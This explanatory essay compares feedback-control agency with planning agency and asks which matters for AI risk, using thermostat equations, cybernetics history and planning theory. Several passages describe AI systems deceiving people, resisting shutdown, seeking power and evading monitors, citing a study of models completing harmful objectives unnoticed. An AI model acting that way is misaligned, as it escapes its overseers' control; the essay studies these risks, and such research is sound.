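# Feedback-controller agency and planning agency: which one matters for AI risk

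## Two meanings of "agent" and the question between them

The word "agent" has two meanings in research on artificial intelligence. In the wider sense, an agent is anything that measures a quantity and acts to keep it near a target, such as a household thermostat. In the narrower sense, which includes chess programs but not thermostats, an agent predicts the outcomes of several possible actions, compares them, and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Researchers who fear that AI systems could escape human control often trace the danger to agency, so it matters which meaning they intend.

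A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops, the heating comes on and the room warms again. A chess program works toward checkmate against an opponent trying to prevent it, and when the opponent blocks one attack, the program usually has another. Both machines reach a target despite interference, but in different ways. The thermostat compares the present temperature with the target and flips a switch. Before the chess program plays a move, it examines several legal ones. For each, it computes the resulting position and the opponent's likely replies, continues like this for several moves, and scores the positions at the end. Most of the positions it examines never occur on the board, and nothing in the thermostat corresponds to them.

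Feedback-controller agency means having a control loop that keeps some quantity near a target despite disturbances. Planning agency means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. One machine can have both. For example, a robot taxi compares routes across a city and uses simple control loops to hold its speed and stay in its lane.

Serious researchers use both senses. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook uses the wide one, and Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) summarise its ranking of agents in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. Simple reflex agents rank lowest. They apply fixed rules to whatever they sense at the moment, and the thermostat is the usual example. Model-based reflex agents also keep some internal record, like a robot vacuum that tracks where it has already cleaned. Goal-based agents check whether a possible action would achieve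 an aim, and utility-based agents score the possible outcomes and pick the highest. Learning agents form a fifth category. Adlam and colleagues reserve the word "agency" for something close to the utility-based kind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places the thermostat below the minimum for an agent, because it only compares the current temperature with its setting. The paper gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, because it senses the effect of its own switching.

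### The basic concepts

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. The thermostat's policy fits on one line, and although the chess program's policy requires a lot of computation, it is still a rule that maps a position to a move. Anything that acts has a policy, so we can't tell whether a system is an agent in either sense just by finding that it has one.

A goal, in the loosest usage, is a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about and to restore after a disturbance. Both a temperature of 20 degrees and checkmate are goals in this sense. Some goals are instrumental, meaning they help reach a further goal. For example, a chess program captures a rook because the extra material makes checkmate more likely. A goal alone does not determine what a system will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone,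 which could deliver a bomb if it had a different goal, and would set the pizza down in traffic if it had the right goal but its map labelled a highway as the delivery address.

Feedback occurs when the results of a system's action return to that system. A person adjusting a shower uses feedback when they feel the water, turn the tap, and feel the water again. A feedback controller measures one quantity, its controlled variable, and acts to bring it to one target value, its set point. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that covers such feedback loops, explains when they settle and when they swing back and forth.

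A world model is information inside a system from which one could predict the result of each possible action. For example, someone deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus knows that rain is likely, that the bus is sometimes late, and that rain ruins books. A thermostat has no world model, which Levine illustrates by wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooling, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps the cooling on.

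Search means generating several candidate actions or plans, scoring each and keeping the best. Adlam and colleagues work through the walk to campus with numbers. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The bus is the better choice if it scores above −3. They treat this arithmetic as an idealised version of weighing things up and do not suppose that people really do it. A system can also have a world model without searching, or search without a world model. A flight simulator contains a detailed model of what each movement of the controls would do, but it never picks one. Someone trying a bunch of keys in a lock is searching and needs no model of the lock.

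Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded actions more frequent. This method can produce a simple reflex or an elaborate planner.

Most of the current worry is about the last concept, the language-model agent. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, so that its outputs trigger actions, such as searching the web or running code, and the results come back to it as text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent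 Systems* (2026) divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

Read literally, these are descriptions of feedback. They mention a loop and a goal but not prediction or comparison, so a thermostat would fit them except that it has no language model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts planning first, defining an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A language-model agent might fit either description. Before issuing a command, the model might compare several courses of action, or it might just produce the command that usually comes next in that type of text.

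### Behaviour, mechanism and origin

Arguments about agency often run three questions together: what a system does, how it does it inside, and what process built it.

Chess shows how the first two differ. Many chess programs play their opening moves from a stored table of positions and good replies. They do no search for those moves, but their play looks just as sensible until the opponent makes a move that is missing from the table. Adlam and colleagues argue that a realistic agent could not get far with a table, because the table would need a separate entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, deadlines and aims. They conclude that a system that keeps choosing well must encode how rain or a late bus changes the value of each option. This argument is convincing against pure tables, but less clearly so against compact rules of thumb such as "carry an umbrella when the sky is dark",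 which can be followed on many days without comparing possible futures.

How a system came to behave as it does is also a separate question from whether it plans. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe a sponge larva that swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and anchors itself in a suitable place on a reef. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan. Natural selection favoured larvae that ended up in good places, but that does not imply that the larva represents a good place. Similarly, an engineer built the thermostat to keep a room warm, but any planning was the engineer's. Levine warns that it is also often wrong to assume that a system trained on a reward by reinforcement learning pursues that reward, especially once it is working in conditions unlike those of its training.

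The two kinds of agency also require different evidence. An observer can mostly check for a feedback controller from outside, by changing the temperature of a room and seeing whether it comes back. Planning agency depends on the system's internal mechanism, so the observer has to look inside the system or devise situations in which a planner would act differently from a system with many habits.

### What "matters for AI risk" means

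The outcome that most alarms researchers is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Behaviors that might lead to it include deceiving people, resisting correction or shutdown, and power-seeking, which means gathering more resources and influence than people intended. Large accidents are also among the possible harms, since a machine can do a lot of damage without deceiving anyone.

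A property matters for AI risk if finding it in a system beforehand would improve a forecast of such conduct or accidents beyond what an evaluator could predict from the system's general ability. Existing tests help little with this. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues that benchmarks for AI agents measure reasoning, choice of tools and completed tasks, and so mix up how intelligent a system is with how agentic it is.

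Some forecasting of this kind has begun. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 language models on motives at odds with human intent, capability to do harm, and ability to evade monitoring. The team then ran the models through simulated scenarios and counted how often each one completed a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with this failure rate, and capability alone did not explain the differences between models. However, the team built the scenarios from the same three factors as the score, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The result also can't settle which notion of agency matters for risk, because all 13 systems were language models and none of the three factors separates planning from other ways of pursuing a goal. Still, the study follows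 the right procedure, which is to measure the property first and then check whether harm follows.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of the evidence in 19 existing studies for eight properties that theories of loss of control rely on, including agency. Its definition of agency includes acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, using tools and pursuing goals, so a single rating covers both feedback loops and planners. The paper rates the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", meaning that it points toward the property but has serious weaknesses. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and are well behind those of late 2026.

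Uuk and colleagues also distinguish capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). This distinction matters when someone infers danger from planning alone. A chess program, for example, plans very well but doesn't resist being switched off. The best-known argument for expecting AI systems to seek power starts from planning agency, but it also depends on premises about what the system knows and what it aims at.

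Which kind of agency matters for AI risk does not depend on which definition of "agent" is correct. The answer may differ between harms, if planning turns out to predict deception while simple feedback loops predict certain accidents.

### Whether agency is one kind of thing

Some researchers doubt that "agent" refers to a single kind of thing. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, Beard denies that agency is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than one people construct for their own purposes. The worry is that treating agency as a natural kind encourages a belief in some ultimate form of it that every partial agent is moving toward, and that this belief influences predictions about AI.

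Chai and Railton reach a similar position. They propose a profile over seven capacities rather than a single definition: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has these capacities barely, if at all. A robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when dust builds up has a low profile, though Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent". AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has several of the seven to a much greater degree. Adlam and colleagues defend the narrow sense but grant that different fields may need different concepts. They mention a proposal in biology that even a memory can count as an agent, because it maintains itself against attempts to suppress it.

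One can resist this by adopting a laxer standard, on which a category is respectable if a working science finds it useful. By that standard, agency does about as well as many biological categories with fuzzy edges. For questions of risk, though, the dispute over natural kinds matters less than the fact, which both sides can accept, that the ingredients vary separately. A system can have a feedback loop without a world model, or the reverse. Each ingredient might therefore predict something different, and an evaluator has to decide which to test for.

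European regulation already contains such a decision. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to consider a list of risk sources. The list includes capabilities such as autonomous operation, long-horizon planning and the control of physical systems, and propensities such as "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, and power-seeking. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents points model providers to the entries on autonomy and planning. An evaluator testing for planning agency will measure how far ahead a model plans and whether its choices change when the consequences change. An evaluator testing for feedback control will ask what quantity the system holds steady, how fast it reacts, what happens when a sensor is wrong, and whether a person can override it. These tests hardly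 overlap, and evaluators have limited time.

Designers face the same choice. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* describes a proposal for AI systems that would work like a scientist, explaining the world from observations and never acting to please people or fulfil ideals. Such a system would have an excellent world model but no feedback loop. That would make it much safer if the danger lies in loops. If the danger lies in planning, designers must also make sure that nothing inside the system compares the effects of its possible answers and picks among them, since an answer that people act on is a kind of action. The opposite design, a fast controller that predicts nothing, has run boilers for generations. It has no plans to conceal, but a faulty sensor can still make it overheat the boiler.

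## Agency as feedback control

The idea that purpose is a kind of feedback came out of weapons research in the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to the short essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

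*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, classifies an object's behaviour from the outside, regardless of how the object is built. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, which the essay defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, and neither does a gun, because someone can fire it at random.

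The last step is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and the correction acts to reduce the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological", the old philosophical word for goal-directed, to mean behavior controlled this way. The word was distrusted because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one. Their definition doesn't require this, since the torpedo's rudder responds to the current error.

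The essay is not quite consistent. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but it also classes some behaviour without such feedback as purposeful, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which ends before any correction could reach the muscles.

### A heated room

Suppose that the temperature T of a room changes according to

dT/dt = 0.1(10 − T + u)

Time is in hours, 10 is the outside temperature, and u is the heating, expressed as the number of degrees by which it would eventually warm the room above the outside. With the heating off, the room drifts to 10 degrees. Now add a feedback controller with a set point of 20:

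u = 4(20 − T)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives dT/dt = 0.1(90 − 5T), which is zero at T = 18, so the room settles two degrees below its set point. This controller produces heat only when there is an error, and holding the room at 18 takes 8 units of heating, which requires an error of 2.

If the outside temperature falls to 0, the equation becomes dT/dt = 0.1(80 − 5T) and the room settles at 16. It cools by two degrees, whereas an unheated room would have cooled by ten. Each degree of error produces four degrees' worth of heating, so the loop has a gain of 4, and the fraction of a disturbance that gets through is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derived the general formula and estimated the gain of practised people holding a moving marker still with a control stick. The gain was at least 30, so at most about 3%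 of each disturbance got through.

Raising the gain shrinks the gap but never closes it. In a real room, heat takes time to reach the sensor, so a very high gain makes the temperature swing. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that overshoots a moving light, corrects too hard and overshoots further the other way. They compared it with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

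A better remedy is to add a term for accumulated error. Let S be the running total of the error, so that dS/dt = 20 − T, and let

u = 4(20 − T) + 0.5S

The room can no longer settle at 18, because S keeps growing at that temperature and the heating grows with it. Everything stops changing only when T is exactly 20. By then S has reached 20 and supplies all 10 units of heating that the room needs. If the outside temperature falls to 0, the room cools at first, then S rises to 40 and the room returns to 20.

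This works only while the heater has power to spare. If its maximum is 17 units and the outside temperature is 0 degrees, the room settles at 17 however large S becomes, and S grows by 3 every hour. If the weather then warms to 10 degrees after a long cold spell, the stored error keeps the heater at full power, and the room warms past 20 toward 27 until enough error in the other direction has brought S down. Engineers call this windup. If the outside temperature is 30, the device can't bring the room down to 20, because it can only heat.

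W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who made regulation a central topic of cybernetics in the 1950s, stated the general limit as the law of "requisite variety". A regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances that require different ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses "requisite variety" broadly, to include physical power and how often a system can intervene. It also defines being in control as the ability both to set goals and to achieve them reliably. By that definition, the heating system meets only the second condition, because a person set its goal by turning the dial to 20.

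### Control of perception, and how to test for it

William Powers, who brought control engineering into psychology, argued in *The Control of Perception* (1973) that behaviour is the process by which organisms control what they sense. He thought most people who borrowed the idea of a controller wrongly assumed that it controls its output. If a candle under a thermostat makes its sensor read 5 degrees too high, a controller that acts on accumulated error will hold the reading at exactly 20 degrees and the room at 15. It controls the room's temperature only as long as the reading depends on the room alone.

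It follows that an observer can't identify a system's goal by looking at what it does with its muscles or its heater, because the output changes with every disturbance. Powers's test looks for the quantity that fails to change:

1. Guess a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it, and work out from physics how far it should move if the system were not opposing the disturbance.
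3. Compare that with how far it does move. If it moves much less, the system may be controlling it.
4. Block the system's ability to sense the quantity. If the system was controlling it, the stability should disappear.

A ten-degree fall outside would lower the room's temperature by ten degrees if the heating stayed constant, but it lowers it by only two. Room temperature is therefore a good candidate for the controlled variable, while the heating, which doubles from 8 to 16, is not. *Dispute PCT* (2022) makes the same point about household heating, where people tend to mistake the furnace's heat for the controlled variable.

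Powers ran the test on people. Four markers moved up and down side by side on a screen, each pushed by its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. He asked each subject to pick a marker and hold it steady. From the handle movements and the disturbances, he computed how much each marker should have wandered and compared this with how much it actually wandered. His index of stability is zero for an uncontrolled quantity and negative for a controlled one. It ran from −4 to −9 for the chosen marker and came close to zero for the rest in ten-minute runs. Subjects lost control of the chosen marker when he covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering any of the others made no difference.

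The subjects could not see the disturbances, yet the correlation between handle position and the disturbance to the controlled marker was normally above 0.99, while the correlation between the handle and the marker was below 0.1. A psychologist who used correlation to find the stimulus behind the behaviour would rule out the marker, which was the only thing the subject was responding to. Likewise, someone who logged the weather and the fuel bill for the room would find that u = 16 minus 0.8 times the outside temperature, and might look for an outdoor sensor that does not exist. With the accumulated-error term, the relation becomes u = 20 minus the outside temperature, whatever gain the designer chose. Apart from the set point, that relation describes the house and reveals almost nothing about the controller.

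One weakness of the test is that many quantities move together. When Powers asked subjects to hold steady something other than a single marker, most eventually found that they could keep two markers level, or three in a straight line. He counted 16 quantities that one handle could control, and an observer has to think of the right one before testing for it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they keep light intensity roughly constant, but the benefit that natural selection favoured was probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators. The test can't identify that benefit, because nothing in the plankton measures it.

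### A marble in a bowl

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* argues against every theory that defines a goal as a state to which a system returns. Its counterexample is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had proposed two marks of goal-directed behaviour: plasticity, which means reaching the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence, which means adjusting when something threatens to keep the system from reaching that state. The marble has both, as does the room with its heating off, which returns to 10 degrees after someone lights a fire and lets it go out.

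Attempts to fix the theory have mostly made it more complex, and Bedau offers a pendulum as a counterexample to nearly every one. If the theory requires two independent variables, he hangs the bob from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, he makes the bob of steel and puts a magnet underneath. Nagel then required that the balance between push and response come from how the system is put together, and not merely from laws of nature. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets this requirement too, because the marble stops returning if the bowl is broken, so its return depends on how the system is put together as well as on laws of nature.

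These replies work against Nagel, but less well against the 1943 definition, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had already confined purpose to active behaviour. The marble is passive, since the push that lifts it supplies all the energy for its return. Powers (1994), in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, develops this point. He imagines a seesaw with a heavy child on one end and a light child on the other, and a bystander who presses down on the light end to keep it level. The light entering the bystander's eyes carries almost no energy and exerts no measurable force on the seesaw, but it triggers a large force, whose energy comes from the bystander's food. The bystander can also decide to hold the board at a slant, whereas the marble's resting place moves only if someone tilts or reshapes the bowl.

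The sensing step of Powers's test also separates the thermostat from the marble, because covering the thermostat's sensor ends its control of the room and the marble has no sensor to cover. Even Bedau's most elaborate pendulum, which hangs over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, has no part that detects where the bob is and adjusts the current to bring it back. The marble is therefore not a counterexample to the definition, provided that the definition requires an energy supply and a sensor and not only a tendency to return.

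Bedau's own solution is that the behaviour of a goal-directed system must be good for something or someone, as a steam engine's steady speed is good for its users. This may well be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal, but it is less useful for forecasting accidents. A heating system left running in an abandoned house benefits nobody, yet it still holds the temperature and can start a fire.

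### A governor that represents nothing

James Watt's governor kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine ran too fast, the arms swung outward and, through a linkage, partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the arms dropped and opened the valve.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computerised one that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, then calculate and apply a correction. Watt's governor does not take these steps. Its arm angle and the engine speed influence each other continuously, and van Gelder argued that "representation" is the wrong word for their relation. He wanted a model of how minds might work without computing over representations. But the example is also a problem for any definition that requires a system to measure and compare, because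 the governor has no number for the speed and no separate part that stores the target.

William Bechtel replied a few years later that the arm angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in operating the valve and its function is to carry that information. Nagel, in a remark Bedau quotes, noted that if the governor is disconnected from the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. So the correspondence exists because someone connected the two, as with any measuring instrument.

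Feedback-controller agency doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. It requires a set point and something in the system that varies with the controlled variable and drives a correction. The governor's arms do this, and the set point lies in their weights and the length of the linkage, so an engineer can change it by changing either. The governor also shares the first room controller's shortcoming, running a little slow under a heavy load. The case does show that a system with a feedback loop need not contain a description of its goal. Whether good control requires a model of the thing controlled is a separate question with its own theorems.

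### Pursuing what does not exist

On the 1943 definition, a goal is a correlation with another object, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that people also pursue objects that are absent or don't exist, and Israel Scheffler developed the objection in 1959. People look for matches in drawers that contain none, and alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone. Since there is no stone to be correlated with or to send signals, the definition absurdly implies that the alchemists' behaviour had no purpose.

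In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier essay. They still held that observable behaviour is the test of purpose, arguing that if a car chases a man, the chase is equally purposeful whether a human or a mechanism is steering. That is a fair reply to anyone who reserves purpose for human beings. It does not resolve the case of the alchemist, because that problem comes from where the definition puts the goal, and a mechanical alchemist would raise it too. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor's and Scheffler's objections apply mainly to the essay's "black box" approach, which excludes a system's internal workings.

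Placing the goal inside the system solves most of the problem. Powers treats the goal as a reference signal, an internal standard for what the system should sense. This standard can exist even if nothing in the world meets it. For example, when it is 0 degrees outside, the room with the 17-unit heater never reaches 20 degrees, but its set point is still 20.

With this repair, the definition can handle a missing object, but it is no longer purely behavioural. While the heater is stuck at full power, it can't offset a further fall in the outside temperature, so Powers's test would find no control. The observer has to ask what the system would do with a bigger heater or in milder weather, or else open the box and read the dial. The repair is also incomplete, because a reference signal explains why someone keeps rummaging until they find a match, but not why they chose that drawer. That choice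 depends on where they believe the matches are.

The frog's strike is a stronger objection to treating agency as feedback control, because the strike is aimed but not corrected. Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha reviews, denied that feedback is the essence of goal-directed behaviour. He thought the essence was an evolved program that encodes the endpoint, and that feedback merely improves precision. His notion of a genetic program has its own problems, but it covers the strike. Feedback control therefore describes one common way of having a goal, but it doesn't account for every purposeful act.

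### Is planning more of the same?

Cyberneticists never saw planning as opposed to feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies prediction as a kind of feedback behaviour. An amoeba follows a source, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be, which the paper calls first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. Such forecasts can improve a feedback loop, but the cat predicts only the mouse's path and corrects toward it. It need not compare the results of running left and running right.

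Powers extended his account from reflexes to complex behaviour by stacking control loops. In his three-level model of a person keeping a spot of light on a target with a control stick, the top loop compares the spot's position relative to the target with the position the person intends. Its output becomes the set point of a second loop, rather than moving muscles directly. The second loop controls the felt position of the stick, and its output becomes the set point of a third, which controls muscle tension.

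The room already contains a two-storey version. The controller with accumulated error can be rewritten as

u = 4(r − T), with r = 20 + 0.125S

The lower loop is the original one, with an adjustable set point r. The upper loop raises r as long as the room is too cold. When it is 10 degrees outside, r settles at 22.5, and when it is 0, r settles at 25. In a thin sense the upper loop has acquired an instrumental goal, because it gives the lower loop a target of 25 to bring the room to 20. Neither loop predicts that raising r will warm the room. The designer built in that assumption, and if someone reversed the heater's effect, both loops would push the temperature the wrong way.

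Stacking leaves out planning, as the example of a power cut shows. Suppose the electricity will be off for three hours and it is 10 degrees outside. A room that starts at 20 degrees will cool to 17.4, while one that starts at 21.5 will cool only to 18.5 and stay closer to 20 on average. Someone who knew about the cut would therefore warm the room beforehand. A feedback controller set to 20 would treat 21.5 as an error and turn the heating down, because it only reduces its present error and will not accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. A designer could add a rule that raises the set point before every announced cut, but then the designer would have done the planning.

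Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes a goal as a prediction that a system makes come true instead of giving up. According to the theory, the brain uses a model to predict what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise the model, which is perception, or change the world until the prediction comes true, which is action.

In the simplest case this is the thermostat in different notation. Suppose the controller's predicted readings follow a bell curve centred on 20 with standard deviation σ. The improbability of a reading T, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability density, is (T − 20)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. If the heating u equals the negative slope of this improbability, then u = (20 − T)/σ². With σ = 0.5 this is 4(20 − T), the controller that left the room at 18. The only change is that confidence in the prediction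 now sets the loop gain, with a smaller σ giving a higher gain.

In fuller versions of active inference, the system considers several sequences of actions, predicts what it would sense after each, and favours the ones whose predicted results best fit its goals and reduce its uncertainty. Such a system could handle the power cut. It is a planner by the definition used here, because it has a world model and searches. The theory covers both kinds of agency in one set of equations, so calling a system an active-inference agent does not specify which kind it is.

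In a related proposal, Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests replacing the utility function, which assigns a score to every possible state of the world, with a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate. His example is an architect whose vision of a great cathedral specifies how the parts fit together, but who might be unable to score a random cathedral or choose between gambles on two imperfect ones. Ngo describes utility functions as shallow but applicable everywhere, and goal-models as deep but local. An agent near its goal can steer toward it as a rocket does, by checking whether it is on track and adjusting.

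This idea adds to that of a set point, since a vision of a cathedral contains far more detail than the number 20. It could also explain why some goals are hard to trade off against others. So far, it lacks an error signal. A thermostat can subtract 18 from 20, but a half-built cathedral differs from the ideal in thousands of ways, and a controller needs a measure of which changes bring it closer. Ngo grants that this distance may be very hard to measure.

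A reader's comment under the post describes a system that has a goal in this form but does not plan. The system is a model trained to predict the moves in recorded games, and it plays by outputting the move it predicts for a player who goes on to win. It plays decently with little compute and no utility function, but it does not reliably choose the move most likely to win. The commenter notes that fully fixing one of its faults, its poor assumptions about its own later moves, amounts to a tree search over possible futures.

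Ngo accepts that steering is not enough for distant goals. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and has to choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo defends the cybernetic picture by arguing that the standards for this choice come from another control loop, in which people adjust their lives to maintain an identity such as "I'm a good person". This may be true of people, and it would explain where the student's standards come from, but the student would still have to predict where each plan leads.

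Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, call a system with a fixed control law autonomous but not agentic, even if it runs for years without help. They measure a system's agency by how much of its own control arrangement it may change while running. In the heated room, the fixed rule u = 4(20 − T) would be on the lowest of their five levels. A controller that tuned its gain, the 4, to suit the house would be on the second level, and one that chose between a radiator and a heat pump would be on the third. The fourth level adds rearranging the components, and the fifth adds changing the target temperature, the 20. These levels don't correspond to the distinction between feedback and planning. A planner with a fixed goal and fixed methods could be on the lowest level, while a controller that retuned its gain by a simple rule could be on the second without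 predicting anything.

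## Agency as planning

A heating system that warmed the room before a power cut would need some way of finding out that a larger error now leads to a smaller one later. Planning is one way to do this. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. List the actions available now.
2. Use a world model to predict the outcome of each action.
3. Score the predicted outcomes.
4. Take the action with the best score.

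If an action could turn out in several ways, its score is its expected value:

E(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, the sum is over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and U(o) is the value of o. Adlam and colleagues point out that the second step involves copying. To compare walking with taking the bus, a planner simulates the same model of the morning twice, once for each choice, whereas a thermostat needs only one copy of its temperature reading.

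To look further ahead, the planner treats each predicted outcome as a new starting point and repeats the procedure. If V(s, d) is the value of situation s when the planner looks d actions ahead, then

V(s, d) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, d − 1)

where s′ is the next situation and V(s, 0) is a quick estimate that involves no looking ahead, such as a count of the pieces left on a chessboard.

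The computation needed to check every plan grows very fast with the number of steps. With b possible actions at each step, there are b^d sequences of d actions. If every chess position offered 30 legal moves, looking two moves ahead would mean examining 900 sequences, four moves 810,000, and six moves 729 million. If each action could also turn out in k different ways, the number would rise to (bk)^d. Practical planners therefore skip most of the possibilities.

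### A detour around a wall

Suppose a robot is on a floor nine squares wide and seven deep, with columns numbered from west to east and rows from south to north. The robot starts in column 2, row 4, and its target is in column 8 of the same row. Between them is a U-shaped wall with its open end facing the robot. The closed end fills rows 2 to 6 of column 6, and the two arms cover columns 4 and 5 in rows 2 and 6. The robot can move one square at a time to the north, south, east or west.

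Suppose the robot's rule is to take steps that reduce its straight-line distance to the target. It takes three steps east, reaches column 5 and meets the wall. Every free square next to it is further from the target, so it stays there.

A robot with a map can use breadth-first search instead. It writes 0 on its own square, 1 on every free square next to that, 2 on every unmarked free square next to a 1, and so on until it numbers the target. After eleven rounds, four of the 54 free squares are still blank, including the target, which gets a 12 in the next round. Tracing the numbers back from the target gives a route of three steps north, six east and three south. The first three steps take the robot further from the target. Because the search marks each square only once, it doesn't have to try all 4^12 (about 16.8 million) sequences of twelve moves.

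A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead gets stuck too. Suppose it looks seven steps ahead and scores each reachable square by its straight-line distance to the target. It never finds a square closer to the target than the dead end, so it walks into the U and stops. If it looks nine steps ahead, it finds a square beyond the wall and goes around.

The rule of stepping closer can be written as a planner that looks one step ahead. It lists four moves, predicts the square each leads to, and picks the one closest to the target. On open ground, an engineer could get the same moves by subtracting the robot's position from the target's and stepping in the direction of the larger difference, much as a thermostat subtracts one temperature from another. The difference between feedback and planning is therefore clear only when the planner looks several steps ahead.

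Getting round the wall does not prove that a robot plans, either. Another robot might head for the target until something blocks it, then turn left and keep the wall on its right until it is closer to the target than it was when it got stuck. This robot has no map, but it reaches the target in 16 steps. An observer could tell it from the map-reader by its route, because the map-reader never enters the U.

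### Four definitions

Michael Bratman's theory of human planning, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), treats an intention for the future as a state that commits a person to doing something and is separate from desire and belief. Many other philosophers have explained intention as some combination of those two. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday, but his plan is partial because he hasn't decided how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has also planned to meet a friend then. He therefore weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting.

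On this theory, plans must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, and the person must work out the means in time to carry them out. The person must also tend not to reconsider plans once they are made. If someone arrives at a theatre and the tickets are more expensive than expected, deciding all over again how to spend the evening may take more effort than it is worth. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reflection.

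In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) had already turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. AI planners of the time were typically designed as if the world would not change while they searched for a sequence of actions. In the new design, one component proposes ways to fill in existing plans, and a filter discards options that conflict with those plans. The agent then fully compares only the remaining options. An override lets some conflicting options through when they concern an urgent problem or a good opportunity. The agent will deliberate about everything if the override is too sensitive and miss important changes if it is not sensitive enough.

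A chess program that analyses every position from scratch would not be a planning agent in Bratman's sense, because it has no standing commitments. It would easily count as an optimiser, however, under the definition in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This depends on the algorithm the system runs, and its behaviour doesn't settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in, for example, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a good shape.

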